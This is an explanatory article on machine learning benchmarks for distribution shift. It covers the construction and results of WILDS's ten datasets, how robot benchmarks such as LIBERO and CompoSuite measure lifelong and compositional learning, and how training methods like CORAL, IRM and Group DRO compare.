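# Benchmarks for distribution shift, lifelong robot learning and compositional generalisation: what WILDS, LIBERO and CompoSuite measure

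## Distribution shift, transfer and composition: the basic ideas

A machine learning model is trained on one set of data and then used on another, and the two rarely match. A model that looked reliable during development can start to make mistakes when a hospital buys a different scanner or a robot is placed in a house with unfamiliar cupboards. Researchers call the difference between the training conditions and the new ones a distribution shift. An in-distribution (ID) test uses the training conditions, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses different ones.

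Some benchmarks create such a difference on purpose, and fix the training data, test data and scoring rule so that separate teams can compare their methods. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets in which the shift comes from real differences between hospitals, cameras, users or years. CompoSuite is a set of 256 simulated robot tasks, each a different combination of arm, object, obstacle and objective. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 simulated tasks for studying how a robot learns one thing after another. These projects share only some of their terms, so a single example helps to show how the terms correspond.

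### One kitchen, three kinds of novelty

A robot that has learned to put mugs away in one kitchen faces distribution shift when its owner moves house and it must do the same job with lower cupboards and light from the other side. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied a very similar shift using a household robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. They trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, kept the number of training samples equal, and tested every version in mock rooms absent from its training data. Performance generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 did about as well as a control trained on data from the test rooms themselves. Both relied on a large stock of other data, from different robots and from the web, and did much worse without it.

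A robot that stays in its first kitchen might learn to load the dishwasher after learning to handle mugs. Practice with mugs may make the dishwasher easier to learn, which is forward transfer. Learning to load the dishwasher may also make the robot much worse at handling mugs, which is forgetting. In lifelong learning, also called continual learning, the learner has little or no access to data from earlier tasks, so it cannot just retrain on all the tasks together. Liu and colleagues describe a robot that could fetch juice from a fridge but fails after learning new tasks. It may have forgotten where the juice is or how to open the door, and the failure alone is not enough to tell which.

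The last kind of novelty is an untried combination of familiar parts. Suppose a robot has handled mugs with a two-finger gripper and plates with a suction cup, and must now move a plate with the two-finger gripper. Success here is compositional generalisation. The survey *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* (2022) distinguishes this from stringing known skills together in time, because when arm, object and obstacle combine, every movement has to suit all of them at once. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports examples of both. A person can coach the model, one verbal instruction at a time, through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which is composition in time. The same model folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, which is an untried pairing of body and task.

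### How a robot learns, and how a test scores it

A robot's policy is the program that turns sensor readings and any instruction into actions. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as a range of starting situations, an instruction, and a success function that returns 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. A perturbation is a controlled change to the task. Gao and colleagues classify perturbations by whether they change the camera images, the wording of the instruction, the movements the task requires, or several of these.

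Success rates are noisy when measured over few rollouts. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 50 rollouts will be within about 14 percentage points of that in 95% of cases. With 10 rollouts, the margin is about 31 points. Robot papers also don't all report the same quantity. Black and colleagues scored their tests in homes by progress through the steps, so putting half the dishes in the sink counted as roughly 50%, but a strict success function would have returned zero.

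Most of the policies in question learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task many times, and training adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a,o,l)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $o$ is what the robot observes, $l$ is the instruction and $a$ is the action that the person took. The technique is called behavioural cloning. One weakness is that a cloned policy's small errors can cause a distribution shift by taking the robot into positions that no demonstrator visited.

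The alternative is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward. The policy acts and receives a number scoring how well it did, and training changes the policy to raise the total. If the only reward comes at the moment of success, early attempts almost never receive one, and the policy has little to learn from. CompoSuite therefore gives partial rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting, while Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by supplying demonstrations.

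Since about 2023, much robot research has moved to vision-language-action (VLA) models. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the term for systems that require both images and a natural-language instruction as input and generate control commands directly. This excludes language models that only choose among ready-made skills. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot data. This makes it harder to show that a test object is new to the model, since the web data may have included similar objects.

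The kind of novelty makes a large difference to such models. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, trained π0.5 further on 7,000 simulated demonstrations of 70 tasks and then tested separate kinds of novelty:

| Test condition | Success rate of π0.5 |
|---|---|
| Tasks from training, with unfamiliar clutter | 62.8% |
| Target objects on the other half of the table | 68.6% |
| Unfamiliar examples of familiar object types | 55.4% |
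| New combinations of familiar subtasks | 46.7% |
| Object types absent from the training set | 26.4% |

Moving the objects generally hurt performance where Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks. The 68.6% is not evidence that moving them helped, because the rows contain different tasks.

They also ran a general-purpose language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on a two-armed version of the benchmark without training it on the benchmark's demonstrations. It scored 41.2% on the standard tasks and 52.4% on those with "new" object types, while π0.5 fell from 68.7% to 18.6%. The language model's figures rest on only 10 rollouts per task, but the pattern makes sense, because the object types were new relative to a training set that GPT-6.1-Sol had never used. Distribution shift depends on the training set as well as the test set, so the same test can be a severe shift for one model and hardly any shift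 for another.

### Domains and mixtures

Koh and colleagues put this relation into a formula. They divide the data into domains, groups with a common source such as one hospital, one camera or one user. Each domain $d$ has its own distribution $P_d$ over inputs and correct answers. The training and test distributions are then mixtures of the same list of domains with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}}\,P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}}\,P_d$$

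The weights $q_d$ in each mixture add up to 1. Only the weights change between training and test, while the distribution of data within each domain stays the same. If model $f$ has average error $R_d(f)$ on domain $d$, its average error on the whole test set is $\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} R_d(f)$. Two standard problems arise from different ways the weights can change.

In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but the proportions differ. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases from a large group and 40% of cases from a small one. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, the overall error is 8.5%. Reversing the proportions raises it to 36.5% for the same model. Researchers usually score models by their error on the worst group, here 40%, because the overall error is a weighted average of the group errors and so cannot exceed the worst one, whatever the proportions.

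In domain generalisation, training and test share no domains, so the training score includes none of the errors that make up the test score. The usual measure is average error over the test data. The learner sees no data from the test domains in advance, not even unlabelled examples. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) uses this to distinguish the problem from unsupervised domain adaptation, where unlabelled test data is available. Real cases can combine domain generalisation with subpopulation shift. In one WILDS dataset, the test satellite images come from later years than the training images, which is domain generalisation, and models are scored across world regions included in training, which is subpopulation shift.

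The same notation covers the other kitchen examples. If each pairing of gripper and object is a domain, a composition test is domain generalisation with the extra guarantee that each part of a test pairing occurred somewhere in training. In lifelong learning, the training weights change over time, first all on mugs and later all on the dishwasher, while the test weights are spread over every task so far.

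### How standard training goes wrong

The default way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model with the lowest average error on the $n$ training examples and pays no attention to which domain each example came from:

$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output for input $x_i$ is from the correct answer $y_i$. Behavioural cloning is ERM with recorded actions as the correct answers. ERM can do well when the training and test distributions are the same, but Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that it may fail severely when they differ.

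A common cause of failure under distribution shift is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction on the training data but breaks when conditions change. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced a clear example on a real robot arm. They further trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on two sets of demonstrations. One set paired camera position A with one object and its instruction, and the other paired camera position B with a different object and instruction. When they then gave the second instruction with the camera in position A, the robot carried out the first instruction. Following the instruction and following the camera view produce the same action on every training example, so the two rules have the same average training error.

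The policy succeeded 20% of the time on such untried pairings. When Xing and colleagues added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions, success rose to 75% and the confusion disappeared. Adding artificially generated views from the other camera position, without new demonstrations, raised success to 55%.

They also worked out how strong the link between camera and task must be. For two sets of demonstrations with nothing in common, the normalised mutual information between them (0 if the camera view tells you nothing about the task, 1 if it gives the task away completely) is

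$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of views and of tasks within each set, measured in bits of entropy. With one view and one task per set, $C=0$ and the link is total. With two equally common views and two equally common tasks in each set, $C=4$ and the link falls to 0.5. It keeps shrinking as variety grows but never reaches zero while the sets stay separate. Overlap between the sets lowers it further, and the third object supplied exactly that.

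More variety can make generalisation worse if it is the wrong kind. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views in a simulated experiment from two to ten by giving each task its own view, success on untried pairings of task and view dropped to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) argues that more data reduces robot policies' reliance on shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

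### Why every test has to assume something

No training method can cope with every possible shift. If the test data bears no resemblance to the training data, nothing learned in training carries over, so Koh and colleagues required each of their datasets to be difficult but solvable.

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for the case of infinitely many possible domains. Even when the correct rule and the set of rules the learner may choose from are fixed, changing the structure that connects seen domains to unseen ones can make the problem harder at a rate beyond any bound set in advance. A guarantee about new domains therefore has to state what makes the seen domains informative about unseen ones.

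*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) studies models that may output several candidate answers instead of one. It shows that, in its framework, learning is impossible when the domains are unrestricted but possible for linear models when the domains share enough structure. This result depends on the number of training domains, which more images from the same hospital do not increase. Halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many domains. The WILDS datasets range from 5 domains (hospitals) to 120,084 (molecular scaffolds, the core structures by which chemists group molecules).

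The three benchmarks connect their domains or tasks in different ways. WILDS supplies training data from several related domains, each labelled, in the hope that a method can find what they have in common. CompoSuite guarantees a connection by building every task from the same short list of parts. LIBERO uses the same robot arm throughout, and its tasks share objects and movements. A good score on any of these benchmarks is much weaker evidence about shifts that break its connection than about shifts that preserve it.

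### Three claims a score may support

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like a school test. A score supports a conclusion only with further assumptions, and a more ambitious conclusion needs more of them. They distinguish five kinds of inference, but for the benchmarks here it is enough to distinguish three claims.

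The most modest claim a benchmark result can support is that one method beats another on that test. This requires a large test set, drawn independently from a single distribution and not used to build the models. Distribution shift makes it harder to collect enough data. Thousands of tissue slides from one test hospital give a precise estimate of a model's accuracy at that hospital, but they are still a sample of only one hospital.

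A bolder claim is that the model has a general ability, such as robustness or compositional skill. To support this claim, scores should hold up on other tests of the same ability, and the test should measure what people mean by the term. Results from ImageNet, the image collection that shaped computer vision in the 2010s, are mixed. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much stronger evidence of which models are better than of how accurate a model will be on other images. Whether rankings hold up equally well on robot benchmarks would have to be tested separately.

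Buyers and regulators care about whether the system will work in use, so what matters to them is the score's predictive validity, or how well it forecasts performance in the real setting. The score also has to reflect what matters in that setting, including how errors affect different groups of people. An all-or-nothing success rate can miss much of this. For example, a robot that leaves a mug on the counter and one that smashes it on the floor both score zero.

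## WILDS: how ten real-world shifts became a benchmark

By 2020 researchers had many tests for distribution shift, but in most of the popular ones the shift was artificial. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits. ImageNet-C adds noise and other damage to photographs. In PACS, models train on cartoons and other stylised pictures and are tested on photos. Datasets with more natural shifts existed, but they were small by modern standards and few people still used them.

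Koh and colleagues accepted artificial shifts as laboratory tools, since changing one thing at a time makes for clean experiments. But they argued that robustness to such shifts does not necessarily carry over to the shifts that systems encounter in use. For example, a method that does well on recoloured digits may not help a hospital with a new scanner. They cited models that handle corrupted images but perform poorly on a different dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

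The first release of WILDS, which Yuan (2020) covered for the technology outlet Synced, had seven datasets. Koh and colleagues expanded it to eight in an interim version, and to ten by the time they presented it at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in July 2021. They started from data that specialists in each field had already gathered, and modified most of it to make the shift clearer and the files easier to handle. Version 2.0 later added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets. According to Stanford's project site, the labelled data and metrics stayed exactly the same, so older scores remain comparable.

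### What a dataset needed to get in

Koh and colleagues set three criteria for each dataset. A standard model had to do substantially worse under the shift than without it. The split and the metric had to reflect a real application, which they checked with specialists. And the dataset had to offer potential leverage, their term for training data from several labelled domains.

The number of training domains varies widely between datasets. The molecule data spans 44,930 scaffolds and the wildlife data 243 cameras, but the tumour data covers only three hospitals.

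An appendix on realism divides real-world relevance into three parts, and a benchmark can fall short on any one of them alone. The data should be what a real application would have available. The task and metric should measure success in that application. Ecologists, for example, may want to know how many animals of each species live in a place, so naming the species in each photo is a less realistic task, though still a useful one. The split should match how someone might plausibly train and use the model. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it at night is an unrealistic split, because any sensible developer would include night photos in the training set.

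WILDS makes compromises on all of this, and they can greatly affect the results. In its RxRx1 dataset, a model must identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments (including no treatment) human cells received, based on microscope images. The test images come from new batches of experiments, and the standard model gets 29.9% of them right. The top entrants in an earlier public competition reached almost perfect accuracy on the same test batches. They had larger images with more colour channels, used heavier models, combined two images of each sample and exploited regularities in the laboratory's plate layouts. They also had the labels of the control samples on every test plate, which Koh and colleagues withheld to match the usual rules of domain generalisation. The competition was arguably more realistic on this point, because laboratory staff would know which samples were controls.

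### Four of the ten in detail

Camelyon17 tests whether a model can detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Its roughly 450,000 images are squares, 96 pixels wide, taken from 50 microscope slides, ten from each of five hospitals in the Netherlands. The model must decide whether the middle of each square contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies validation data for choosing the model's settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Half the images in each split contain tumour, so the metric is plain accuracy and guessing would score 50%. Earlier research suggests that the images differ between hospitals mainly because each hospital stains its tissue differently.

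The standard model scored 93.2% on the training hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth as the test hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, so 70.3% is probably closer to a bad case than to a typical result for a new hospital. The 84.9% is somewhat inflated because they stopped training when accuracy on the fourth hospital peaked. Accuracy on the fifth also depended heavily on the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. The public leaderboard therefore requires ten runs for Camelyon17, compared with three for most other datasets.

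The wildlife dataset, iWildCam, has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps, fixed cameras that react to heat or motion. The model chooses among 182 labels, including "empty", the correct label for about a third of the photos. Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to the test. A separate ID test uses photos that the training cameras took on other days. Each camera repeatedly photographs the same background, and often the same few species, so a model can learn to associate a background with an animal without learning what the animal looks like.

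The metric is macro F1. For each species, precision $P$ is the share of the model's sightings that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the real sightings that the model finds. The F1 score combines them as

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the plain average over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. On this measure the standard model falls from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones. Its accuracy over all photos falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Someone who mainly wants the bulk of the photos sorted could call this shift mild, while a conservationist looking for endangered species would call it serious.

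FMoW (Functional Map of the World) consists of satellite images that a model must sort into 62 types of building or land use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. The training images date from 2002 to 2013, the test images date from 2016 onwards, and those from the years between are used for validation. Every period includes images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and the score is the model's accuracy in the region where it is lowest. On the test images, accuracy was 32.3% in Africa and above 55% in every other region.

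CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers judged each comment, and a majority vote decided whether it counted as toxic. Koh and colleagues split the articles randomly between training and test, so the training and test comments are similar. The shift comes entirely from the scoring, which focuses on small groups. For each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), the researchers divide the comments that mention it, whoever wrote them, into toxic and non-toxic. This gives 16 overlapping groups, and the score is the lowest accuracy in any of them. Without the division by toxicity, a model could be equally accurate on two identities while flagging harmless comments about one and missing abuse of the other.

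The standard model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly but only 56.0% in the worst group. It was less accurate on toxic comments than on harmless ones, and toxic comments that mention other religions were among its weakest groups, at 57.4%. This differs from the usual worry about toxicity filters, which is that they flag harmless comments about minorities. Toxic comments are a minority of the training data, and giving them more weight in training narrowed the gap. So some of the 36-point difference comes from a general tendency to miss toxic comments, whatever identity they mention.

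### Ten gaps and four kinds of comparison

The table gives the results for standard training on all ten datasets.

| Dataset | What the OOD test singles out | Metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | New cameras | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | A new hospital | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | New batches of experiments | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
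| OGB-MolPCBA | New molecular scaffolds | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat fields in new countries | Detection accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | The worst group | Accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | New countries, worse of town and country | Correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
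| Amazon | New reviewers, 10th percentile | Accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The datasets use different metrics, so ranking them by gap makes little sense. The ID column also means different things in different rows.

GlobalWheat is the clearest example of a performance gap that may not come from the distribution shift alone. The model has to draw a box around every head of wheat in photos of fields taken from above. The training photos come from Europe and the test photos from North America and Australia. A convenient way to get an in-distribution (ID) score is to test the same model on new photos from Europe, which Koh and colleagues call a train-to-train comparison. The model scores 77.1% on those photos and 51.2% on the ones from the other continents, a gap of 25.9 points.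 But wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads are harder to tell apart. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the test fields are harder, which would lower the score even of a model trained only on those fields.

Write $S(A\to B)$ for the score of a model trained on data from $A$ and tested on fresh data from $B$. The train-to-train gap is then the sum of two differences:

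$$\underbrace{S(\text{train}\to\text{train})-S(\text{test}\to\text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}\;+\;\underbrace{S(\text{test}\to\text{test})-S(\text{train}\to\text{test})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

Measuring how much the shift alone lowers performance would require a second model trained entirely on data from the test domains, with as many labelled examples as the original had. None of the ten datasets has enough test-domain data for this. The mixed-to-test comparison is a substitute that needs less of it. It moves part of the test data into the training set, removes other training examples to keep the size about the same, and tests on the remaining test data.

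For wheat, Koh and colleagues moved half the photos from each test location into training. On the other half, the model trained on this mix scored 63.3% and the original model 49.6%. The gap shrank from 25.9 points to 13.7, so roughly half of the apparent drop came from harder photos. The drop caused by the shift may be a little above 13.7 points, because the mixed model also has to handle European wheat and might do worse than a model trained only on photos from the test locations.

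In individual fields, the difficulty of the photos doesn't always match the effect of the shift. Even the mixed model scored only 34.7% on one set of photos from Maricopa in the United States, which have strong contrast and leaves hiding some of the wheat. On photos from Saskatoon in Canada, the mixed model scored 78.3% and the original 77.1%, so moving to another continent made almost no difference.

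Controlling for difficulty can narrow or widen the gap. In FMoW, the model's worst-region accuracy on images from the training years was 58.3%, giving a gap of 26.0 points. When Koh and colleagues mixed later images into the training set, worst-region accuracy on the later test images was 48.6%, which narrowed the gap to 16.3 points. In RxRx1, the gap grew from 6.0 to 9.9 points because the train-to-train test set contains slightly more of a rare cell type on which models do badly, which had lowered the ID score. PovertyMap, where models estimate household wealth from satellite images of African villages, is the only other dataset in the table with this control.

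The 22.9-point gap for Camelyon17 combines the effect of new patients with that of a new hospital, because the ID images come from the same slides as the training images. In a small check, Koh and colleagues moved one of the ten test slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This is good evidence that the shift causes part of the drop, but the size of that part is uncertain. The 11.9-point gain has a standard error of almost 4 points from the variation between training runs alone, and it depends on a single randomly chosen slide. Koh and colleagues think it probably understates the effect, since one slide is so little data.

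Train-to-train comparisons are easier to defend for iWildCam and for Py150, a code-completion dataset, because both have many domains. Random assignment should make the training and test domains about equally hard, but chance can still produce differences between groups of domains. Accuracy on iWildCam's 32 validation cameras was 62.7%, about nine points lower than on its 48 test cameras, partly because fewer of the validation cameras' photos were empty.

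For OGB-MolPCBA, the ID score comes from a random split. Koh and colleagues shuffled all the molecules, ignoring their scaffolds, and trained and tested a new model. This changes the test set as well as the training set, so it does not fully control for difficulty. They could not run a mixed comparison because every test scaffold has exactly one molecule, which cannot be in both the training and test sets.

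The weakest comparison is the one for CivilComments and Amazon, which sets a model's average score against its score on a group for which it performs poorly. This almost guarantees some gap. In the Amazon dataset, models predict star ratings from the text of reviews, and the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model is more accurate for about 90% of reviewers. Each reviewer has only 75 test reviews, so accuracy would vary between reviewers by chance alone. Koh and colleagues calculate that if the model were equally good for everyone, the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%, compared with an average of 71.9%. Chance therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap. Little of the rest arises because the test reviewers are new to the model, since even among reviewers from the training set the 10th percentile was only 57.3%, 3.5 points above the figure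 for new reviewers. Some people may write reviews that give little hint of how many stars they chose.

The choice of validation data also affects the gap. Koh and colleagues chose their models' settings using OOD validation data because they wanted to improve OOD performance. When they chose the settings for Camelyon17 using data from the training hospitals instead, the ID score rose to 98.7% and the test score fell to 65.8%, a gap of 32.9 points. Reasonable choices give gaps for this dataset ranging from about 12 to about 33 points.

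The gaps are therefore a rough guide to how much a shift lowers performance, but they are more useful as a fixed baseline for new methods. Koh and colleagues ask developers to report ID scores alongside OOD scores, because a model that is better overall will often improve on both.

### How shifts compound

The 32.3% accuracy on later African images in FMoW is surprising because accuracy on African images from the training years was 69.1%, well above Europe's 58.4%. Between the older and later images, accuracy fell by 36.8 points in Africa but by only 6.7 points over all regions. A developer could have checked accuracy by region on old images and average accuracy on new ones without finding anything alarming.

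Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period than other regions, and that its mix of buildings is unusual. African images in the dataset show far fewer recreational facilities and many more single homes. A shortage of training images can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania also has few images and accuracy there did not fall much.

PovertyMap has a milder version of the same pattern. Moving to new countries lowers the overall correlation between predicted and actual wealth only from 0.82 to 0.78, but much of that correlation comes from telling towns apart from villages. Within urban or rural areas alone, whichever has the lower correlation (usually rural), it drops from 0.57 to 0.45, three times as much. A shift does not always hurt the worst-served groups much more than the average. On Amazon, new reviewers lower average accuracy by 2.8 points and 10th-percentile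 accuracy by a similar 3.5.

### The datasets that did not make it

Koh and colleagues also tried several datasets that they left out. According to a summary from the Stanford AI Lab, they excluded datasets either because performance barely dropped or because the disparities had causes other than distribution shift.

The clearest case of other causes is a dataset of police stops in New York under the policy known as stop-and-frisk. A model uses what an officer could observe before the stop to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Koh and colleagues say they oppose the policy, including any version improved by machine learning. They set the model's threshold so that it identified 60% of all the weapons. Among the pedestrians it flagged, 13.5% of those who were Black had a weapon, compared with 36.2% of those who were white.

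A shortage of training examples from the group does not explain this result. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, and training only on stops of Black pedestrians left the figure at 13.1%, so a mismatch between training and test data is not the problem. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for some groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

The stop-and-frisk case casts some doubt on two datasets that WILDS did include, CivilComments and Amazon. Koh and colleagues judged those two by comparing average performance with performance on the worst group, and stop-and-frisk would also have shown a large gap by that measure. They could not train a model on each group in CivilComments and Amazon because the groups are too small, and they acknowledge that some groups may be harder for reasons unrelated to the shift.

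A dataset on how proteins bind to DNA failed for a different reason. The task was to predict where two proteins, MAX and JUND, attach to the genome in types of cell that were absent from training. When the test cells came from the liver, MAX scores fell from 68.3 to 45.0, a drop as large as Camelyon17's. But a model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6, so nearly half the drop reflected harder data. Koh and colleagues then tested on each cell type in turn. For MAX, the average gap was no longer significant. For JUND it was 11 points, but training was unstable, and a model trained on several cell types together did clearly worse than models trained on one each. If a model cannot fit all the domains even after training on them, a better method for handling shift is unlikely to help.

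The shifts in the driving dataset BDD100K barely hurt accuracy. The task was to say which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in a photo. A model trained on a mixture of day and night photos scored 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on photos taken outside daylight hours. Training in New York and testing in California lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 86.9%. Other researchers had found that models do worse on the dataset's night photos when they have to outline objects or mark their positions. Koh and colleagues point out that it's easier to notice tail lights in the dark than to draw an accurate box around the car.

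The remaining rejected datasets consisted of reviews. When models trained on Amazon reviews up to 2013 rated reviews from 2014 to 2018, the largest loss in any year was 1.1 points compared with a model trained on the later period. On reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, the largest loss was 3.1 points. When product categories were new to the model, the loss was 7.8 points for clothing and 2.0 for pet supplies, with smaller or no clear losses in most others. Yelp's gap between the average and the 10th-percentile reviewer was 15.5 points, close to Amazon's 18.1, but chance alone would produce a gap of 11.4 points because each Yelp reviewer had only 25 test reviews.

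### What the selection does to the numbers

WILDS includes only datasets where the shift causes a large drop in performance, so its ten datasets are no evidence of how common large drops are. Similarly, a drug trial that enrols only sick people can show whether the drug works but not how many people are sick. WILDS was built to compare training methods, and a shift that doesn't lower performance is useless for that purpose.

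Counting the rejected candidates as well would not give the true rate either, because Koh and colleagues did not sample the candidates at random. They worked with specialists who already had trouble with distribution shift, and looked where trouble seemed likely. The rejects do show that some shifts that sound serious are harmless for some tasks. They also make it hard to call a whole dataset fragile or robust. For example, the benchmark includes Amazon reviews with a shift to new reviewers, but not with a shift to later years.

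Selection can also inflate the measured gaps. Each gap is partly due to chance, so a rule that keeps large gaps tends to select those that chance has inflated. Choosing the most distinctive hospital as the test hospital in Camelyon17 also increases the gap. A new hospital picked at random would probably give a smaller drop, but five hospitals are too few to estimate how much smaller.

The leverage criterion removes cases at the other extreme, where the shift is too abrupt to learn from the training data. One example in the paper is a hospital that suddenly changes how it carries out a procedure, so that the same measurements mean something different. Privacy law and commercial secrecy keep many other medical and educational datasets out of public benchmarks. WILDS therefore covers shifts that are harmful, potentially solvable and for which data can be published. These may be quite different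 from the mix of shifts that a hospital or company will encounter.

### Robots, which WILDS left out

WILDS has no robot dataset, although Koh and colleagues list robotics among the fields where distribution shift matters most, citing trouble with weather, lighting, new locations and the move from simulation to the real world. The driving photos were the closest they came to including robotics, but performance on them didn't drop. They attribute this to the task, since most of what a robot or a self-driving car has to do is difficult to express as choosing a label or predicting a number. They speculate that shift affects these harder tasks more, and the night-time results on marking and outlining objects are consistent with this.

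A robot benchmark also cannot copy the WILDS design unchanged. WILDS covers only cases where the model does not influence the data it receives. A tumour classifier can be wrong about one image without changing the next, but a robot's mistakes affect what it encounters afterwards, so two policies tested in the same kitchen can face different data.

Koh and colleagues also kept simulated data out of WILDS, though they accept that training on simulated data and testing on real data can be a realistic shift when real data is much harder to collect. Robotics is an obvious candidate for this kind of shift, but CompoSuite and LIBERO use simulation for both training and testing, so neither measures it directly.

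## Attempts to close the WILDS gaps since 2021

The original WILDS paper also tested three training methods that, unlike ERM, use domain labels. Koh and colleagues chose CORAL and IRM to represent research on domain generalisation, and Group DRO to represent research on subpopulation shift.

### What CORAL, IRM and Group DRO add to ERM

CORAL (correlation alignment) tries to make data from different domains look alike inside the model. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer turns the features into a prediction. For each training domain $d$, CORAL computes the features' averages $\mu_d$ and their covariance matrix $C_d$, which records how they vary together. It then adds a penalty for differences between domains, in outline:

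$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\sum_{d<d'}\Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_{d'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_{d'}\rVert^2\Big)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one hospital's darker stain shifts the features, CORAL pushes the model towards features that the stain doesn't affect. But if one camera mostly photographs impala and another mostly turkeys, features that identify animals well should have different averages at the two cameras, and CORAL penalises that difference too.

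IRM (invariant risk minimisation) allows the features to differ, but requires a single final classifier to be the best one for every domain. Suppose grassy backgrounds go with impala at one camera and with turkeys at another. The best way to use a "grass" feature then depends on the camera, so IRM discourages the model from using it. Finding the best classifier for every domain at each training step would be slow. The usual version multiplies the model's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and checks how fast each domain's error $R_d$ would change if $w$ moved:

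$$\text{average loss}+\lambda\sum_{d}\left(\frac{\partial R_d(w\cdot f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^{2}$$

The penalty is zero when scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any domain. This condition is easier to meet than the original, so a model can satisfy it and still rely on the grass.

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

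$$\min_f\;\max_d\;R_d(f)$$

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so those groups have more influence on the next update.

On most of the WILDS datasets, none of this helped. The table gives OOD scores for six of them, using each dataset's own metric:

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
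| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

IRM scored 15.1 on iWildCam mainly because it failed to learn the task. It scored only 22.4 on familiar cameras, where ERM scored 47.0, so its gap between familiar and new cameras was less than half of ERM's. Koh and colleagues suspect a fault in how the standard code estimates IRM's penalty, which can come out too low when a domain has few examples. CORAL's estimates of covariance matrices were also very rough, because each training batch held only eight examples per domain by default.

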